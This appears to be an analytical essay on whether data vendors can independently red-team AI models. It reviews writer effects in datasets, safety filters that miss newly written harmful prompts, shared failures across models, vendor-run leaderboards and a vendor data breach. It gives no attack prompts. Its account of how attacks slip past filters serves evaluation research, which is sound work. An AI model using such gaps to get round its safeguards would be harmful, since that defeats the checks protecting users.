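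When Geva and colleagues told BERT, a language model from 2018, who had written each example, its accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. A writer's identity gives no information about science, so it can only help if the writer has habits that hint at the answer, such as making the right option the longest. They then trained BERT to identify the writer from the example alone, choosing between a dataset's five most productive writers and "other". On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five writers of CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 for those of MNLI.

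The main experiment compared two ways of splitting each dataset into training and test data. One tested BERT on a random sample, so most of the test's writers also appeared in the training data. The other tested it only on questions by five writers whose work was not in the training data. The table shows how much accuracy changed for five such groups in each dataset.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Change with unseen writers, in points | Average |
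|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −16.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −1.1 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | −4.6 to +2.5 | −0.8 |

The OpenBookQA tests had only about 45 to 130 questions each, so the individual figures are rough. But all five groups scored much lower, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Geva and colleagues also checked whether the unseen writers' questions were simply harder. They took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved between 10% and 30% of each writer's questions from the test data into the training data, removing other questions to keep the training set the same size. If a writer's questions were just harder, training on a few of them shouldn't help much with the rest. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers. In MNLI,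 accuracy barely changed, so the differences there came mostly from difficulty.

The same check shows that a writer effect can exist without a drop in score. The two most prolific CommonsenseQA writers wrote easier questions than average, and BERT scored 4 and 8 points higher on their questions than on a random sample, even before it had trained on any of them. It still improved after training on some of their questions. If a vendor's new writers produce weaker attacks, the attack success rate could therefore stay the same, and the vendor could wrongly conclude that its old test was independent.

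Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training data and the test. That wouldn't remove habits that all workers pick up from the same instructions, like the dominant wordings that Parmar and colleagues found. Geva and colleagues' experiment also can't separate the effect of a writer's style from that of their favourite subjects, but this matters less for red teaming, where repeating either one makes a test easier for the trained model.

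### Hate-speech detectors and their authors

The largest drops attributed to shared authors come from hate speech detection on Twitter. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) re-examined two detectors, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and the other by Agrawal and Awekar, whose reported F1 scores were above 90 out of 100. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and R is recall (the share of hateful tweets that the detector flags). The figures below average the F1 for each class of tweet.

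Test tweets had leaked into the training of both detectors. Badjatiya and colleagues had computed word meanings from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had tripled the number of hateful tweets by copying them before splitting the data into training and test sets, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both. Arango and colleagues calculated that this would happen to about 38% of the hateful tweets. Fixing these mistakes lowered the detectors' scores by 20 and 15 points.

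A second, less visible problem was that two people had written 65% of the hateful tweets, and one of them had written almost all of the racist ones. Arango and colleagues calculated that a program that only recognised these two accounts would score 87. They then divided the data again so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets.

| Training data and test | Badjatiya detector | Agrawal detector |
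|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Leaks fixed, authors shared | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| No shared authors | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| No shared authors, more varied hateful tweets | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Outside dataset, original training data | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Outside dataset, more varied hateful tweets | 51.6 | 54.1 |

Without shared authors, the detectors called almost everything harmless. They found 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

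These drops of 29 and 45 points overstate the effect of shared authors, because the new division changed the training data as well as the test. In one of the three versions, all 4,099 hateful training tweets came from at most three prolific people. A detector trained on so few people's hateful tweets will be bad at recognising anyone else's, even if it doesn't rely on clues to who is writing. The scoring also changed, from three classes (racist, sexist and neither) to two. A better way to isolate the effect would be to train each detector once, then compare its scores on new tweets by people in its training data and on tweets by people who aren't.

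Arango and colleagues showed that more variety helps. They allowed each author at most 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from a second collection. With no shared authors, the scores recovered to 78.4 and 75.8. But the second collection supplied 1,430 hateful tweets and no harmless ones, so a detector could get part of that score by recognising which collection a tweet came from. On an outside dataset, scores improved by only 4 to 7 points. The detectors found far more of the hateful tweets there but also flagged many more harmless ones.

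Arango and colleagues needed to know which tweets had the same author, and few datasets record this. One research team gave them the information privately. The organisers of another dataset refused, citing European privacy law and arguing that detection should focus on language, not users. Data vendors pay their workers, so they already know who wrote what.

A new source doesn't always lower the score. *APEACH* (2022) introduces a set of Korean hate speech and harmless text that crowdworkers wrote from scratch. It tests detectors trained on news comments from an older dataset, BEEP!, on both BEEP! and the new text. One detector's F1 fell from 0.83 on BEEP! to 0.81 on the new text, and the other's rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The first detector's underlying language model had already been trained on many news comments, which may have given it an advantage on BEEP!. When the second detector was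 trained on the new text and tested on BEEP!, it scored 0.75, so a drop in one direction is little evidence of a drop in the other. Different sizes and mixes of training data could also explain part of that difference.

### Repeated attacks and retraining

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers try to get offensive messages past a filter, retrained the filter on the messages that got through, and repeated the process. Workers had two tries at each point. They scored 91% of the possible points against the first filter, then 51% and 32% in the next two rounds.

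Dinan and colleagues then changed the task so that workers had to continue a conversation, where a message could be offensive because of what came before it. The workers' success rate rose to 58%, even though the filter had been trained on all three earlier rounds. They came from the same kind of workforce as the earlier attackers and followed much the same rules, so the rise probably had little to do with new writers. Neither the training data nor the earlier tests included this kind of attack.

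Part of the rise could come from the filter's design, since it judged each message without seeing the rest of the conversation. Dinan and colleagues' later results suggest that much of the problem was a lack of training on attacks like these. After they trained a filter on the new attacks, it scored 59.0 without seeing the conversation and 66.4 with it.

The same paper shows that a large drop can partly reflect how the attacks were chosen. Dinan and colleagues trained another filter on Wikipedia comments and 3,000 offensive messages that workers had written without trying to beat a filter. It scored an F1 of 88.0 on ordinary offensive messages and 41.8 on the attacks, a fall of 46 points. Similar workers wrote both sets, using the same definition of "offensive". But every attack had already fooled a filter built from the same Wikipedia comments, so the attacks would be hard for this closely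 related filter too. A fairer comparison would score the filters on everything the workers tried, including the attempts that failed.

Training on attacks helped. The filter trained on all three rounds of attacks scored 67.6 on held-out attacks, compared with 41.8 for the other filter, and lost about 4 points on ordinary messages. However, both tests came from the same rounds of work as the training data, so the 67.6 is like a score on a test from the vendor that supplied the training data.

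*Checking HateCheck* (2022) suggests holding out whole categories of examples to find out how a filter handles a kind of attack that nobody has collected. HateCheck is a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors that covers hatred towards seven groups of people. A detector trained on some of those cases could pass the rest and still miss hatred towards an eighth group. The paper trains detectors with whole categories removed and tests them on those categories, as a stand-in for what the test suite leaves out. This is a good control for shared blind spots, but it only works for categories that somebody thought to include.

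Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran the attack-and-retrain cycle for 20 rounds. The model's task was to decide whether a statement followed from a paragraph. The researchers used only ten paragraphs so that a model could improve quickly, and they compared three ways of collecting training data. One group of workers wrote statements with no model to fool, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. No worker took part in more than one group.

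The test was about as independent of the training writers as such a test can be. Three of the paper's authors wrote 680 examples, and five other researchers wrote 320, without a model to attack. The best model, trained on data from the third group, was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was right about 79% of the time. Scores were only slightly higher on average on held-out crowdworker examples than on the researchers' examples, so changing the writers made little difference.

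The models' gains shrank more when the source texts changed than when the writers did. On two tests that used other texts, the models from all three groups did about as well as Wallace and colleagues' starting model. The 20 rounds had made a model better at handling new writers on the same ten paragraphs, but not at the task in general. One of the two tests came from the same family as the starting model's training data, so there may have been little room for improvement on it.

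This fits Ziegler's suggestion that frequent retraining would have pushed Redwood's contractors to find new tactics. The third group's statements were more varied than the others' and became more complex over time. Wallace and colleagues also found that the attacks helped a model other than the one the workers had attacked. But the result came after many rounds, and ordinary data gave the higher score for the first four. A vendor that does one or two rounds of red teaming shouldn't expect the same benefit.

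### Safety filters on new prompts

Current safety filters, which label requests safe or unsafe before a chatbot reads them, have shown much larger drops. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public filters on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts, or others like them, may have been in its training data.

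The 57-point gap is partly due to the mix of prompts. The public set includes 500 harmless chats, while only ten of the 145 new prompts are harmless. An untrained program that called everything safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. For a fairer comparison, the last two columns of this table count only harmful prompts. They are estimates from Young's figures, and assume that each filter did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on the public set's harmless ones.

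| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Most of the gap disappears for Meta's Llama Guard, which caught about one harmful prompt in five from either source. The gap remains large for the other two filters.

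Young also meant the new prompts to be harder, and wrote them to look less openly harmful than the public ones. Young acknowledges that they may favour the styles of attack that were expected to succeed. Some of the labels are debatable too. One new prompt labelled harmful asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Many people would say that a filter should let this through. The labellers agreed closely about the new prompts, but Harvey and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't make labels right. A filter trained on different harm guidelines would lose points for following those guidelines.

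The new prompts were hardly any harder for Llama Guard, which is some evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain Qwen3Guard's drop. But Llama Guard caught so few of the public prompts that it had little room to do worse. The best control would be a third set of prompts, newly written but as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of those, the drop would come from harder prompts and different labels. If it caught far fewer, it would have overfit the public datasets.

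*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) changes the source without writing new prompts. It tests detectors of malicious prompts on 18 datasets, which hold 105,000 prompts in total, and compares two ways of dividing them into training and test data. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers mix all the prompts, split them into five parts, and test on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset appears in both training and test. In the stricter method, they train on 17 datasets and test on the one left out. A developer with several suppliers could do the equivalent by leaving out one vendor's data.

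Before leaving out any dataset, the study merged two of them because both came from attacks on chatbots with the same password-protection instructions. Data from two vendors who work from the same brief could also need to be merged.

Of the 17 remaining datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Ordinary cross-validation can mislead here because a detector that learns to recognise the format of these 11 datasets can label their prompts correctly without understanding them. This shortcut doesn't work on a new dataset.

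Papers that introduce new filters now often report scores on both the dataset used for training and outside datasets. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trains its filter on one of three datasets and tests it on all three. Its largest version has an F1 of 87.54 on AEGIS 2.0 after training on that dataset's prompts. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) also tests its filter on outside datasets, where it beat others trained on the same data in five of six tests. These results help in choosing a filter, but a filter can rank first on an outside dataset and still score poorly there. The datasets' makers also set their own rules for what counts as unsafe, so a drop in score between datasets reflects both new prompts and new rules.

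### From these results to frontier models

Writer effects were largest where a small model learned from a few thousand examples written by a few dozen people. They were small in MNLI, which has 400,000 examples spread more evenly among its writers. A frontier model is trained on far more text than BERT was, and its safety training may combine several vendors' work with synthetic data and reports from real use. For ordinary harmful requests, that training is probably more like MNLI. For specialised hazards such as virology, a vendor may have only a few dozen qualified people, so the data may be more like OpenBookQA.

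These studies don't justify adding their point drops to an attack success rate, but a hypothetical example shows that even a gap that looks negligible on these benchmarks would matter on a safety test. Suppose a same-vendor test gives an attack success rate of 2%. Adding 0.8 points, the average writer effect on MNLI, would raise the rate to 2.8%, or 40% more successful attacks. Adding OpenBookQA's 16.7 points would raise it to 18.7%, more than nine times the original rate.

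Results on filters are more relevant, because developers put filters in front of their chatbots and may buy the training data for them from vendors. A red-team test of the whole system measures the filter and the model together. On the estimates above, Qwen3Guard would let through about 9% of harmful public prompts and 70% of the new ones. If the model behind it answered 5% of the prompts that got through in both sets, the attack success rate would be 0.45% on the public prompts and 3.5% on the new ones. Both rates look low, but the second is almost eight times the first. If the filter and the model were trained on the same vendor's data, they would probably fail on some of the same prompts, and the gap could be wider.

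None of these experiments tested a current chat model against both automated attacks and a new group of human attackers. The closest published figures are in the system cards for OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.20, where results differed between sources of prompts. But those prompts also differed in difficulty and type of task, so the gaps can't be attributed to shared writers.

A suitable experiment would repeat the comparison proposed for Redwood's filter on a current chat model. The vendor's own workers and a new group would each attack two versions of the model, one trained on the vendor's safety data and one trained without it. The evidence so far suggests that the vendor's own test would understate the rate, but it is not enough to estimate reliably by how much.

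## What follows when competing developers buy from the same vendor?

Competing developers often buy from the same vendors. Surge AI has displayed the logos of five competing developers, and *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as Mercor customers. A gap in one vendor's data could therefore affect several chatbots. A vendor may also publish rankings that compare its customers' models.

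### Do models that share data fail on the same attacks?

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term "component-sharing hypothesis" for the idea that systems with common parts, such as training data or an underlying model, tend to fail the same people. For example, if every employer screens CVs with similar software, an applicant whom one program wrongly rejects may get no interviews anywhere.

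One measure of shared failure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people and both fail the same 3%, the ratio is 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 3. A ratio of 1 means the systems share no more failures than expected by chance.

Bommasani and colleagues tested the hypothesis with small models that make predictions about people. On 1,000 German credit records, for instance, one model predicted whether a loan was good or bad and another whether it exceeded a certain amount. The two models trained either on the same records or on separate random samples from the same pool. Across three datasets and four types of model, training on the same records generally led to more shared failures. The error rates were almost identical either way, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

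The two conditions resemble two ways of buying from a vendor. Developers can buy the same off-the-shelf dataset and train on identical records, or place separate orders and get different records from the same workforce. By this analogy, separate orders should lead to fewer shared failures, but only if the orders are small. The gap between the conditions closed as the datasets grew, because two large samples from one pool have similar contents. The experiment did not test records from a different pool, which would correspond to a different vendor.

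Sharing an underlying model had less consistent effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to spot earrings and necklaces in celebrity photos. Models trained only on these photos shared more failures than models built on CLIP, a vision model with much broader training. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the photo-only models picked up quirks of the photo collection. A chatbot might likewise pick up more of a vendor's quirks if it has little other training in what to refuse. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a 2026 paper, cites this work as evidence that sharing training data or a foundation model makes systems exclude the same people. The experiments support this for training data, but not reliably for foundation models.

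*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. It used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's, with 349 models, and Stanford's HELM, with 71. When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

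Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues also estimated how much the match rate rises when two models have something in common. The table gives the increases in percentage points.

| What the two models have in common | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | Not estimated |
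| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On HELM, accurate models from different companies matched more often than average models from the same company. Competing developers' models may therefore converge on the same mistakes as they improve, whether or not the developers share a vendor.

Neither Kim and colleagues' main analysis nor Bommasani and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of shared web data and similar designs. The figures for models by the same developer don't isolate the vendor effect either, because such models probably share vendors but also share web data, engineers and training methods. If competing developers use the same vendors, the vendors' influence would also raise the match rate between competitors, so the 60% average would already include it.

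Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An undisclosed common component seems likely, but outsiders can't tell whether it is data, an underlying model or something else.

These questions also test knowledge rather than refusal. To isolate the vendor's effect on safety, researchers could train two copies of each of two different base models, one on vendor A's safety data and the other on vendor B's, and then run the same new attacks on all four. If models trained on the same vendor's data failed on the same attacks more often than models trained on different vendors' data, the vendor would be the likely cause.

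Shared failures would be worse in some respects and better in others. Suppose five chatbots each give harmful answers to 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, about 23% of attacks will work on at least one chatbot, but only about one in three million will work on all five. If the chatbots fail on exactly the same attacks, 5% will work on all five and the rest will work on none. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer, and doesn't care which chatbot gives it, is better off when the failures are independent. Identical failures are worse for a company that uses one developer's model to check another's, and they mean that an attack posted online works on every product.

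### Vendors that rank their customers' models

Scale AI began publishing rankings of leading models in May 2024. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) promises "neutrality and integrity" and private prompts that developers can't train on. A developer could find the prompts in its logs after a test, so Scale normally ranks a developer's models only the first time it tests any of them on those prompts. Scale may make exceptions for major launches, but it greys those models out and notes the risk.

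This rule covers developers that have seen the test prompts, but not those that have bought training data from the people who wrote the prompts. The launch post doesn't identify which of the ranked companies are customers. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* points out that Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. It proposes that companies like Scale publicly disclose their financial ties to the developers they rank.

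The same article simulates two vendors that act in good faith, using GPT-4o as the workers of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the workers of the other. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two models' answers to 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred the same model 39.1% of the time. That model's Elo rating, a chess-style score that many chatbot rankings use, was 1003 with GPT-4o as judge and 959 with Claude.

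The simulation probably overstates the effect of using a real vendor. A single language model's preferences are more consistent than those of hundreds of workers, who often disagree, and language models tend to favour their own writing. The simulation also measured general preference, not safety. But it shows that a vendor could favour its customers without leaking any test questions.

Scale's safety ranking, which it retired in January 2025, came closer to a same-vendor red-team test. According to Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, ten full-time red teamers wrote the 1,000 prompts, and the same team judged the replies using harm definitions Scale had written. The ranking counted only seriously harmful replies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 8, GPT-4 Turbo came sixth with 20, and GPT-4o came last of eight with 67.

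Only 12 harmful replies separated first place from sixth, and the margins of error were between 8 and 11, so a small advantage from shared data could have changed the order. If training on similar attacks had helped GPT-4 Turbo resist ten more prompts, it would have tied for second place. The 1,000 prompts also came from only ten writers. At the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier for prompts by the same writer, they provide about as much information as 48 independent prompts.

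Scale took some precautions. The red teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without aiming at a particular model, and someone who had not seen any model's replies chose the final set. Scale also disclosed that the team had practised most on Llama-2-13B-Chat, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. It acknowledged that this practice could help those models if their training data included past attacks, or hurt them because the red teamers knew their weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo finished sixth and Claude 3 Opus third, but two rankings are too little evidence to show an effect either way.

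Customers are more likely to be ranked unfairly if a vendor keeps only the attacks that work on their models. Suppose models A, B and C each fail on 20% of attacks, independently of one another, and A and B belong to customers whose models the vendor attacks every day. The vendor builds a test from equal numbers of attacks that worked on A and attacks that worked on B. A fails on all of the first half and 20% of the second, or 60% overall. B also fails on 60%, but C fails on only 20%, although all three models are equally safe.

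Scale AI's newer safety ranking partly deals with this problem. *Fortress* describes attacks related to weapons, terrorism and crime, which red teamers developed against "a balanced distribution of leading models to mitigate bias". This makes the comparison fairer among those models, but a model the red teamers didn't use could still have an advantage.

The Fortress ranking may also conflict with the first-time rule, which Scale's website still states. The ranking includes Anthropic models released more than a year apart, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. Scale may have made exceptions or changed the private prompts. Half of the original 1,010 prompts are public, so any developer could have trained on those.

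Scale has also been ranking Meta's models since Meta bought its stake in the company. Scale's *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 25 models respond to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and revised scoring criteria that a language model had drafted. Three of Meta's Muse models ranked highest, scoring 88.4%, 84.9% and 80.6%, compared with a median of 71.4%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%.

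Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the three language models that judged the replies. This matters because Kim and colleagues found that language model judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Rein and colleagues repeated the scoring with three different judges and got almost the same ranking. They also keep half of the conversations private to detect models trained on the public half.

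Neither safeguard covers the possibility that the criteria suit Meta's models. If clinicians on Scale's platform had also written crisis-support data for Meta, the Muse models would have learned those clinicians' idea of a good reply. There is no public evidence that this happened, and there are simpler explanations. Meta may have worked harder on crisis support, or its models may write replies of a length that scores well, since Rein and colleagues found that the ranking is sensitive to length.

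Scale's other rankings don't suggest general favouritism towards Meta. Of the 17 rankings that show a leading model in an October 2026 copy of Scale AI's leaderboard page, Meta's Muse models lead five, Anthropic's five, OpenAI's four and Google's three. On Fortress, Muse Spark is only joint 22nd. Meta could still have a narrower advantage on tests like DistressBench, where experts' views of a good answer determine the score.

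Scale also runs a ranking, SEAL Showdown, based directly on its contributors' preferences. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the votes come from unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries. If some of them also do paid work comparing answers for developers, those developers' models may have learned to give answers the voters prefer.

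### One breach, several developers

Attackers who break into a vendor may find material from several developers. In March 2026, hackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI services. According to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, LiteLLM said someone had taken over a maintainer's account and published two unauthorised versions on 24 March. The malicious code collected passwords and access keys from systems that installed it. Mercor confirmed the breach about a week later and said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

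Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nolan reports that samples the gang published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. She also describes unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) states outright that the breach exposed AI training information and that Meta stopped working with Mercor, but it is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, so it is weak evidence for either claim.

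In June, Mercor published the results of its investigation, which it conducted with help from outside forensic firms. Mercor (2026) says that the breach affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts and no employee data. It says the effect on customers' information was "very limited" because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It also says that all the frontier labs have since increased their work with it.

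These accounts establish that attackers got some information about experts and customers, but not which customers or what kind of information. Mercor has a commercial reason to play down the damage, and an extortion gang has a reason to exaggerate it. None of the accounts reports that the attackers took test sets.

A vendor like Mercor could hold both training data and tests, because its projects range from writing ideal answers to writing questions meant to make a model fail. If attackers stole a developer's safety training data from such a vendor, they could look for kinds of attack that the data didn't cover. If they also stole the test set, they could see which of those gaps the tests missed too, so the developer probably hadn't noticed them. If they published the test prompts, other developers might collect them from the web and accidentally train on them, which would make those developers'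 scores on that test less reliable.

Using separate vendors for training data and tests makes attackers less likely to get both, but more likely to get at least one. Suppose each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year. With one vendor, there is a 2% chance that attackers get both the training data and the test. With two vendors whose breaches are independent, the chance that they get both falls to 0.04%, but the chance that they get at least one rises to almost 4%. The LiteLLM attack is a reason to doubt that breaches are independent, because two vendors that both used the tool could have lost their data in the same week.

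## Can a company that sells training data count as an independent tester?

Using different vendors for training data and tests also changes each vendor's incentives. A vendor that sells both may want a good score to please the customer, or a bad one because the customer might buy more data to fix the problems.

### What a vendor gains from a harsh test

Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on a vendor's training data and $500,000 on its red-team tests, and the vendor makes a 20% profit on both, or $2 million from the data and $100,000 from the tests. If a harsh test makes the developer five percentage points more likely to buy its data elsewhere next year, the vendor loses $100,000 in expected profit, as much as it earned from the tests. The vendor can make the test easier without falsifying anything, for example by assigning less experienced attackers or counting borderline answers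 as safe.

Now suppose a harsh test also has a 50% chance of leading the developer to order another $2 million of safety data. That chance is worth $200,000 in expected profit, so a harsh test is profitable unless it raises the developer's chance of leaving by more than ten percentage points. Failures help sell data. Scale AI has promoted SOTA+, a type of training data, by saying that each item makes at least two leading models fail.

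The amounts are invented. In practice, the risk of losing the customer probably depends on who will see the result. Engineers who order a test to find weaknesses before a release want a long list of failures, but a developer that plans to publish the score or show it to a regulator may not. A vendor could therefore run a harsh test, sell the developer data to fix the failures, and then run an easier test. The attack success rate would fall even if the data had no effect.

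The vendor's interest in finding failures also depends on what data it has already sold the developer. It has a commercial reason to look for gaps in that data, which would reduce shared blind spots. If it has never sold the developer data on attacks in Swahili, for example, a failure in Swahili is a chance to sell some. It has much less reason to check whether the data it did supply worked, because a failure on weapons after it has sold the developer 50,000 examples about them suggests that the examples were poor.

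Reputation should discourage both leniency and exaggeration, but only if customers can tell when a test was wrong. A developer whose model scores 2.4% on a test and then fails far more often in public can't easily tell whether the vendor was lenient or its workers never thought of the attacks that succeeded. Developers also can't easily share what they learn with each other. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under these contracts, the assessor's findings and even the contract terms are confidential, and OpenAI must approve any publication in writing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published their results. These contracts are with testing organisations, but data vendors work under confidentiality agreements too.

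OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. That policy rules out a bonus for a good score, but assessors may still hope that a good score will win them another contract. A data vendor has more future business to lose than an organisation that only runs tests.

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the prospect of future business influences ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Another study it cites found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its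 business-oriented ratings team. This is a reason for vendors to separate testers from sales staff, but a red-team job that Scale advertised in 2026 combined customer relationships with work on benchmarks.

### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should pay a tester comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to its pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions.

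Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, even though an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certification. A reputation for leniency therefore brought in business. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently saved money by not taking all the measurements.

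With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants, beginning in 2009. They left 240 plants under the usual system and changed the rules for the other 233 in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
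- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, where auditors didn't expect checks. The table compares the share of readings within the legal limit according to the auditors and to the colleges. The figures are approximate sums of the study's regression estimates.

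| Plants | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to rechecks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the limit. For dust and other airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' readings still fell in this range, compared with 14% of the colleges', so some false reporting probably continued.

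Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules. So the improvement did not come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

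The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Auditors' reported readings at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when they began to be paid for accuracy, but this pay began at all these plants at once, so something else could have caused the rise. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A flat fee from a central fund, for example, would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. OpenAI's policy of never paying for a particular result resembles the flat fee, but OpenAI still chooses its assessors and pays them itself.

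### Where pollution audits and AI tests differ

A second laboratory can check a plant's dust emissions by measuring them again, but an attack success rate is harder to check because it depends on which attacks the testers chose. A second red team could test the same model in good faith and get a different rate. A second group could recheck the first team's verdicts on a sample of the model's answers, say 200 of 1,000. That would catch lenient judging, but not attacks missing from the test.

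The worry in Gujarat was dishonesty, and better incentives reduced it. A vendor's test can mislead even if everyone is honest, and paying its workers from a central fund wouldn't give them new ideas for attacks. Assigning vendors at random would help only if it kept a developer's data suppliers from testing its models. If five vendors were qualified and the developer bought training data from two, a random draw would pick one of those two 40% of the time. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but there may be far fewer vendors that can attack a frontier model.

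The experiment also didn't test the effect of selling a client both audits and other services, which is the question with data vendors. The auditors' reports included advice on reducing pollution, but the researchers changed how plants got and paid for audits, not what else auditors could sell them. Credit ratings are a closer comparison in one respect, because the evidence on them concerns how much future business is at stake.

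Plants and developers may also want different things from a test. A plant gained little from an accurate reading above the pollution limit, because the regulator could cut off its electricity. A developer that finds a weakness before release can fix it and avoid embarrassment. I therefore expect much less deliberate leniency in private red teaming than in Gujarat's audits. Tests that a developer publishes, or needs for a regulator's approval, are more like the audits. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

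### Scale AI, the US government and Meta

Scale AI's independence is affected by its past or present customers, a large shareholder and a government role. In February 2025, Scale announced that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had chosen it as the first company to serve as a third-party evaluator of AI models. The two were to develop tests together. Developers could volunteer their models for testing and decide whether to share the results with the institute.

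Scale AI had a possible conflict of interest before Meta invested in it, because it sold training data to companies whose models it might test. On a research page that appears to date from early 2025, Scale wrote that it has many partners across the AI community and takes "neutrality seriously".

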